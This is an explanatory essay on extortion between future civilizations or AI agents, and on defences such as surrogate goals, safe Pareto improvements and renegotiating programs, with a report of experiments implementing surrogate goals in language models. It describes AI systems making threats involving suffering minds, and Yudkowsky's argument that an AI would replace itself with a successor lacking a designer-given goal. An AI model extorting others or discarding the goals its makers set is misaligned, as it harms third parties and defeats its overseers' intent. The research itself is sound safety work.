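Giving in to threats is also dangerous, because it rewards threateners and gives them resources for their next attempt. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

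### How much value executed threats could cancel

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value while using only a small share of its resources. Their argument applies to any groups with different values that bargain over the future, whether or not they are separate civilizations. For example, suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. The total is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe.

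The result depends heavily on the factor of 100. If the factor is k, the total becomes negative once executed threats take more than 1/(1 + k) of resources. That is half if k is 1, about 9% if k is 10, and about 0.1% if k is 1,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways harms could dominate. Suffering may matter more than happiness, or extreme suffering may take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to compensate for it. There may also be a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be, so extra harms would keep adding up after extra goods stopped doing so. Someone who rejects all of these possibilities needs to worry only if executed threats take a large share of resources.

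It is optimistic to assume that the other 99% of resources goes to good things. If only a tenth of resources produced anything good and k were 100, threats carried out with 0.1% of resources could cancel all of that good. MacAskill himself estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5–10% of what it could be.

It is harder to say whether executed threats would ever take 1% of resources. To be persuasive, a threat has to be only slightly worse for the target than the concession. If threateners never went further than that, executed threats would harm targets, by the targets' own values, about as much as the concessions they refused would have. This harm could cancel most of the future's value only if threateners demanded most of what existed and usually failed to get it. But threateners have little reason for restraint when causing harm takes few resources. A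 threatener that was unsure how much its target cared could then threaten a hundred times more suffering than it thought necessary.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into threats in depth, and that little has been written about them publicly, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They still conclude that we should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires considerable sacrifices. They are unsure, though, whether groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

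### Compromise and trade

Civilizations with different values could also benefit from making deals with one another. Tomasik argues that compromise usually serves competing value systems better than a fight for complete control. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way and a group that wants to maximize total happiness gets every other reachable galaxy, so both get nearly everything they want.

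Trade could also reduce suffering directly. An indifferent civilization might agree to run its digital workers without pain in return for a small payment, if painless workers were almost as productive. But paying one civilization to stop causing suffering could give others a reason to start causing it.

The gains are large in the galaxy example because the people who get the Milky Way have little use for a second galaxy. If both sides instead valued resources linearly, twice as many galaxies would be twice as good. If each also wanted to fill them with something the other considered worthless, trade would add almost nothing to what each could do with its own share. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who both value worship but have different gods, so no act of worship satisfies both. Some "hybrid goods" could satisfy two linear value systems at once, such as a society that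 is both very happy and very wise, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such goods to be uncommon.

Linear values also make war more tempting. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their resources would accept a guaranteed 25 units over an even chance of 100 or nothing, even if fighting wasted no resources. With linear values, they would accept less than 50 only because fighting is wasteful. Civilizations that never stop expanding probably have values closer to linear, since they always want more. They would still gain from peace, because dividing the region would avoid the waste of fighting over it.

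### Whether many agents would cause suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect far more future resources to go towards happiness than towards suffering. They think the values of future agents will often agree with the values we would hold after careful reflection, or be unrelated to them, but will seldom oppose them. For example, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible has nothing against happy lives.

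They acknowledge that an indifferent agent might create suffering minds to blackmail an altruistic one, but they expect this to involve few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. They also argue that a civilization would need to be well coordinated to avoid extinction and settle space.

DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that game theory offers several explanations for why rational agents pass up huge gains from cooperation, so an act that is bad for everyone need not be rare. DiGiovanni added that suffering is simple to produce, while many people think a good future needs many ingredients. A future with only some of them might contain plenty of suffering and little of value. Even agents who shared our values could increase suffering by spreading life.

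The two sides also disagree about how many more resources future agents will devote to altruistic aims than to directly opposed ones. In one estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume 40 times as many, while DiGiovanni considers 10 to 1 the highest ratio that seems justified. Either ratio could give a negative total. At 40 to 1, this happens if the harm from each unit of resources spent on opposed aims counts for more than 40 times the good from each unit spent on altruistic aims.

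Brauner and Grosse-Holz are probably right that few agents would want suffering for its own sake. Their argument is weaker when suffering is a means to something else, because the agents indifferent to suffering, whom they find reassuring, are the ones that would use it as leverage. Good coordination within a civilization is also little evidence of how it would treat strangers. Still, a threat is carried out only if the threatener has committed itself and the target refuses to give in, whereas an altruist can create happiness without anyone else miscalculating.

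## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A civilization rewards extortion if it gives in to threats, but refusing risks having a threat carried out. Surrogate goals are a proposal for making threats harmless even if they are carried out. An agent adopts an extra goal that its makers don't mind seeing violated, hoping that threateners will target that goal instead of anything that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first account and coined the term in 2017. Both were thinking about AIs in general, not civilizations in space.

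### The platinum sphere

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive. A civilization that cared about suffering could adopt a similar goal, so that threats carried out against it would produce spheres instead of minds in agony.

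Suppose a target loses 10 units of value when it gives in to a threat and 100 when a threat is carried out. If it gives in to 90% of threats and the threatener carries out the other 10%, the expected loss per threat is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. If a surrogate goal deflects every threat, the executed threats cause no loss by the target's original standards, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

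The remaining 9 is all extortion payments. Alice now thinks the sphere would be terrible, so she gives in as often as before. If the surrogate goal made threats more than about 2.1 times as frequent (19/9), she would be worse off than without it. Baumann therefore wants to combine surrogate goals with other defences. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that if threateners punish a later policy of refusal, the punishment falls on the surrogate too.

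### Conditions for deflecting a threat

Baumann picks an object that almost never occurs by chance so that Alice's concern about spheres doesn't distract her from her other goals. She could also mind only spheres made to carry out a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade. The surrogate goal also has to be unrelated to the original goal. If it were "prevent murder", killing Alice would violate both. Bob might still threaten both goals to raise the stakes, so Baumann suggests that Alice should mind larger spheres more, without limit. Bob could then raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one.

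Bob also has to believe that the new goal is real. If he thinks it is a ruse, he threatens Alice's life as before, and she is no worse off than if she had never changed her goals. She should announce the change before making it, because afterwards she would prefer to keep her dread of platinum spheres secret. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people infer what an agent wants from what it does. Alice takes precautions against death every day, but a well-designed surrogate goal gives her nothing to do about platinum spheres, so her behaviour provides no evidence that she cares about them. Advanced AIs might avoid this problem if their makers can let others inspect their goals.

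Baumann's next condition is threatener-neutrality: threats should be about as attractive to make as before. If making a sphere is much easier than committing murder, Bob will extort Alice more often. If it is much harder, Bob loses from the change and may punish Alice to discourage it. That punishment would target her original goals, which she still has when she decides whether to change. Neutrality can also be lost later, for example if new mining methods make platinum cheap.

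Surrogate goals are more complicated with many agents. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, Bob may prefer the original threat because it still works on all of them at once. Several compassionate civilizations would have the same problem, since one act of cruelty would horrify them all. Baumann proposes that agents' surrogates overlap as much as their original goals do. He admits that it is unclear how agents would coordinate on this, and some might gain by choosing a surrogate that few others share.

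### Private information and stability

Even if Alice makes spheres and murder equally attractive on average, Bob may know something she doesn't about what each would cost him. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models the tradeoff this creates. Bob threatens whichever goal is cheaper for him to violate. The surrogate then reduces Alice's expected loss from executed threats by

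p × T × P(surrogate cheaper),

where p is the probability that Bob carries out the threat and T is the harm an executed threat does to her original goal. But whenever the surrogate is cheaper, Bob also has less to lose if talks fail, so he can demand more.

In Baumann's example, the two costs vary independently and follow bell curves of the same width. If their averages are equal, the surrogate deflects half of all threats. If Alice lowers the surrogate's average cost by two standard deviations, it deflects 92%, but her expected bargaining loss is about 3.6 times as large. She can't have both a high chance of deflection and a negligible loss. The exchange is still worthwhile if T is large enough, and one would expect T to be largest for threats of astronomical suffering.

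Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who arrived at a similar idea independently, raises a different objection in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He imagines an AI whose goals rank a piece of paper bearing a particular string of characters as the worst thing that could exist. Threats against the AI would then target the paper. The goal would also limit the damage if an error reversed the AI's goals, because the AI would fill the universe with paper instead of agony. But the AI would realize that nobody would ever make such paper if its goals didn't mention the paper. By its own standards, it should therefore build a successor without that goal, and threats would again target what its makers care about.

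Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its modified goals, though he isn't sure how best to build this in. He sees no difficulty for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the best overall policy in advance and sticking to it. Such an agent can treat threats against spheres as serious without changing its goals, because doing so is part of the best policy. Yudkowsky instead suggests choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway. Deleting the goal would then leave those events unprevented, so the AI has a reason to keep it, though it must spend some effort preventing them.

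### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is usually hard to tell whether a deal between rivals qualifies, because they disagree about what would happen without it. If each side expects the other to back down, neither will accept an even split. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because it leaves everyone at least as well off however the original conflict would have gone.

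Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, define this formally. Start with a set of games and some assumptions about how the outcome of one game relates to the outcome of another. Game Y is a safe Pareto improvement on game X if, for every combination of outcomes v that the assumptions allow,

uᵢ(v_Y) ≥ uᵢ(v_X) for every player i,

where uᵢ is how much player i values an outcome. They mainly use two assumptions. Players never use a strictly dominated move, meaning one that does worse than some other move whatever the opponent does. And players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the moves and in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs.

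*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve.

| Moves | Original payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

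Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic situation is unchanged. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the chance that the other player dares is less than one-sixth. Nobody does worse under the new payoffs in any row.

To bring this about, the players first commit to what they will actually do for each pair of announcements, and then each announces "dare" or "swerve". If both announce "dare", they collide with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. In the other three cases, B makes a humiliating concession that it would never normally choose. The concession is worth 8 to A and nothing to B, and A pays B enough to produce the payoffs in the table.

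In a simpler case, two sides facing war might agree to hold a lottery that gives each the disputed territory with the probability that it would have won by fighting. In the earlier example of a region worth 100, this raises each side's expected payoff from 30 to 50. If they can't agree on the odds, they could simulate the war and honour the result, though the simulated soldiers might suffer.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often such improvements exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements much more common and much larger than earlier methods did, and letting them destroy some of their own winnings also helped. If the players can instead sell an outsider a bet on how their game will turn out, an improvement exists in almost every game where their interests are not exactly opposed.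 But payments also make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they allow one side to take most of the gain. Because the games had random payoffs, the results don't show how common improvements would be in real conflicts.

### Whether self-interested agents would agree

An agent might refuse an arrangement that would benefit everyone because it fears that others would exploit its willingness to accept. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025; first released in 2024) investigates when this fear is unjustified. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. The paper studies programs that can renegotiate, which first work out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If those plans clash and both programs propose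 the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, each follows its original plan.

They prove that a player never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its program if the player is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. This holds whatever else the player believes about its opponent, even if those beliefs are wrong.

The two sides might still propose different improvements, so in a second result each program offers a set of acceptable outcomes. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to use such a program. When both do, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for it, where an outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. For example, suppose two assistants are scheduling a meeting. Each side's favourite slot is worth 3 to that side and 1 to the other, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both. Renegotiation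 then guarantees each side at least 1.

This in effect guarantees that conflict will leave nobody worse off than complete surrender would. The guarantee has little value in a dispute over 100 units of territory where surrender leaves a side with 0 and war is worth 30 to it, but it is very valuable when the alternative is that a threat is carried out which the target considers far worse than giving up everything.

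The proofs assume that players submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. In CLR's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni says the assumption about punishment may fail if agents set their demands using crude information, such as whether an opponent renegotiates at all. DiGiovanni also says the second result's program needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which encourages opponents to bargain harder. DiGiovanni thinks unpublished work shows that the main argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but says this needs checking.

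### Whether safer conflict encourages aggression

In 2021 the researcher Vojta Kovarik objected that surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements work as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though neither existed. In his example, a merchant's caravan commits to treating bandits' water guns exactly like real guns, and the bandits switch to water guns. The caravan's payoff against real guns is 3 for giving in and −2 for resisting. Against water guns, the payoffs are 4 and 9, because nobody gets hurt. Once bandits use water guns more than half the time, the merchant does better by sending caravans that always resist, so bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns.

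The merchant does not have to plan this. If merchants with stubborn caravans make more money, stubborn caravans will spread. Kovarik expects something similar when companies or governments repeatedly send AIs to bargain for them, because the companies or governments that choose more aggressive AIs will outcompete the rest.

Oesterheld answered that he and others working on the idea already knew of this requirement, and that it can often be met. He agreed that it would be a problem if someone planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years and made many decisions differently in the meantime. The problem does not arise if an agent changes its own goals immediately, because the new goals then guide all its later decisions. Delegation can also avoid the problem. For example, two clients could pay their lawyers according to the payoffs of the safer game, which gives each lawyer every reason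 to take that game seriously. A client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer than usual, though Oesterheld doubts that clients can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer will be.

Kovarik grants that surrogate goals would work in some settings and that very advanced AIs might meet the requirement more easily than people. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of the requirement. An agent that demands 60% of the prize whether or not its opponent joins the scheme meets the first, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the opponent wouldn't join. It is unclear whether opponents should accept the first version or insist on both.

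### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The surrogate goal succeeds if the model becomes as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as it originally was to the ordinary one.

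They compared four methods, sampling 20 answers per scenario:

- a single prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which means further training, on examples of the desired answers
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat and then answers the translation without seeing the original
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation step

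Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the single prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for all the models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so its three-step results were usable in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and over 10 for the single prompt when models answered without reasoning first. The single prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores.

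These models are now far behind the best ones, which might follow a plain instruction more reliably. More importantly, the experiments tested only how targets respond. No threatener chose between the two threats, so the experiments did not test whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and direct its threats at it.

### Civilizations that share no history

Some of these conditions could hold even between aliens. Physics is the same everywhere, so any technological species could understand a description of an object that never forms naturally. A surrogate modelled on burning money might also avoid much of the uncertainty about the resources each threat would require. Suppose a civilization objected to a rival's threat to run meaningless calculations exactly as much as to a threat to run minds in agony on the same computers. Carrying out either threat would take about the same hardware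 and energy, whatever the rival's technology. But if third parties punished torture and ignored pointless arithmetic, extortion would become safer for the rival and probably more common.

Credibility would be much harder to achieve. A civilization could lie about its goals, and distant telescopes could not detect a surrogate goal that never affects behaviour. The civilization could send a copy of its AI for inspection, but the rival would still have to verify that the copy matches whatever controls the fleets at home. If the rival doesn't believe the surrogate goal is real, this does little damage, because the rival then makes the threats it would have made anyway. A surrogate goal is therefore safer to try than a joint scheme such as a lottery, where a side that wrongly trusts the other could hand over territory and get nothing in return.

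The results on program games apply poorly here, since they require each side to read exactly what the other would do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that require less, such as never using a certain weapon, because the other side can detect a violation by watching what happens. Telescopes could detect a violation years later, but that helps only if the victim survives or someone else can punish the offender.

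Kovarik's objection becomes more serious over long periods. A civilization that adopted a surrogate goal a hundred million years before contact would make all its later decisions knowing about that goal. Oesterheld's answer covers this case only if whoever makes those decisions genuinely holds the surrogate goal the whole time, and Yudkowsky doubts that the goal would be that stable. The order of decisions also matters. If a civilization settles its demands before adding the surrogate goal, the decision-makers who choose how hard to bargain have nothing to fear from surrogate threats.

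Settlements that split off from a single civilization would be in a better position. Before leaving, they could agree on matching surrogate goals, build them into AIs of a common design, and learn how to check that one another's AIs had these goals. Those checks would remain useful as long as the settlements kept recognizable versions of the design.
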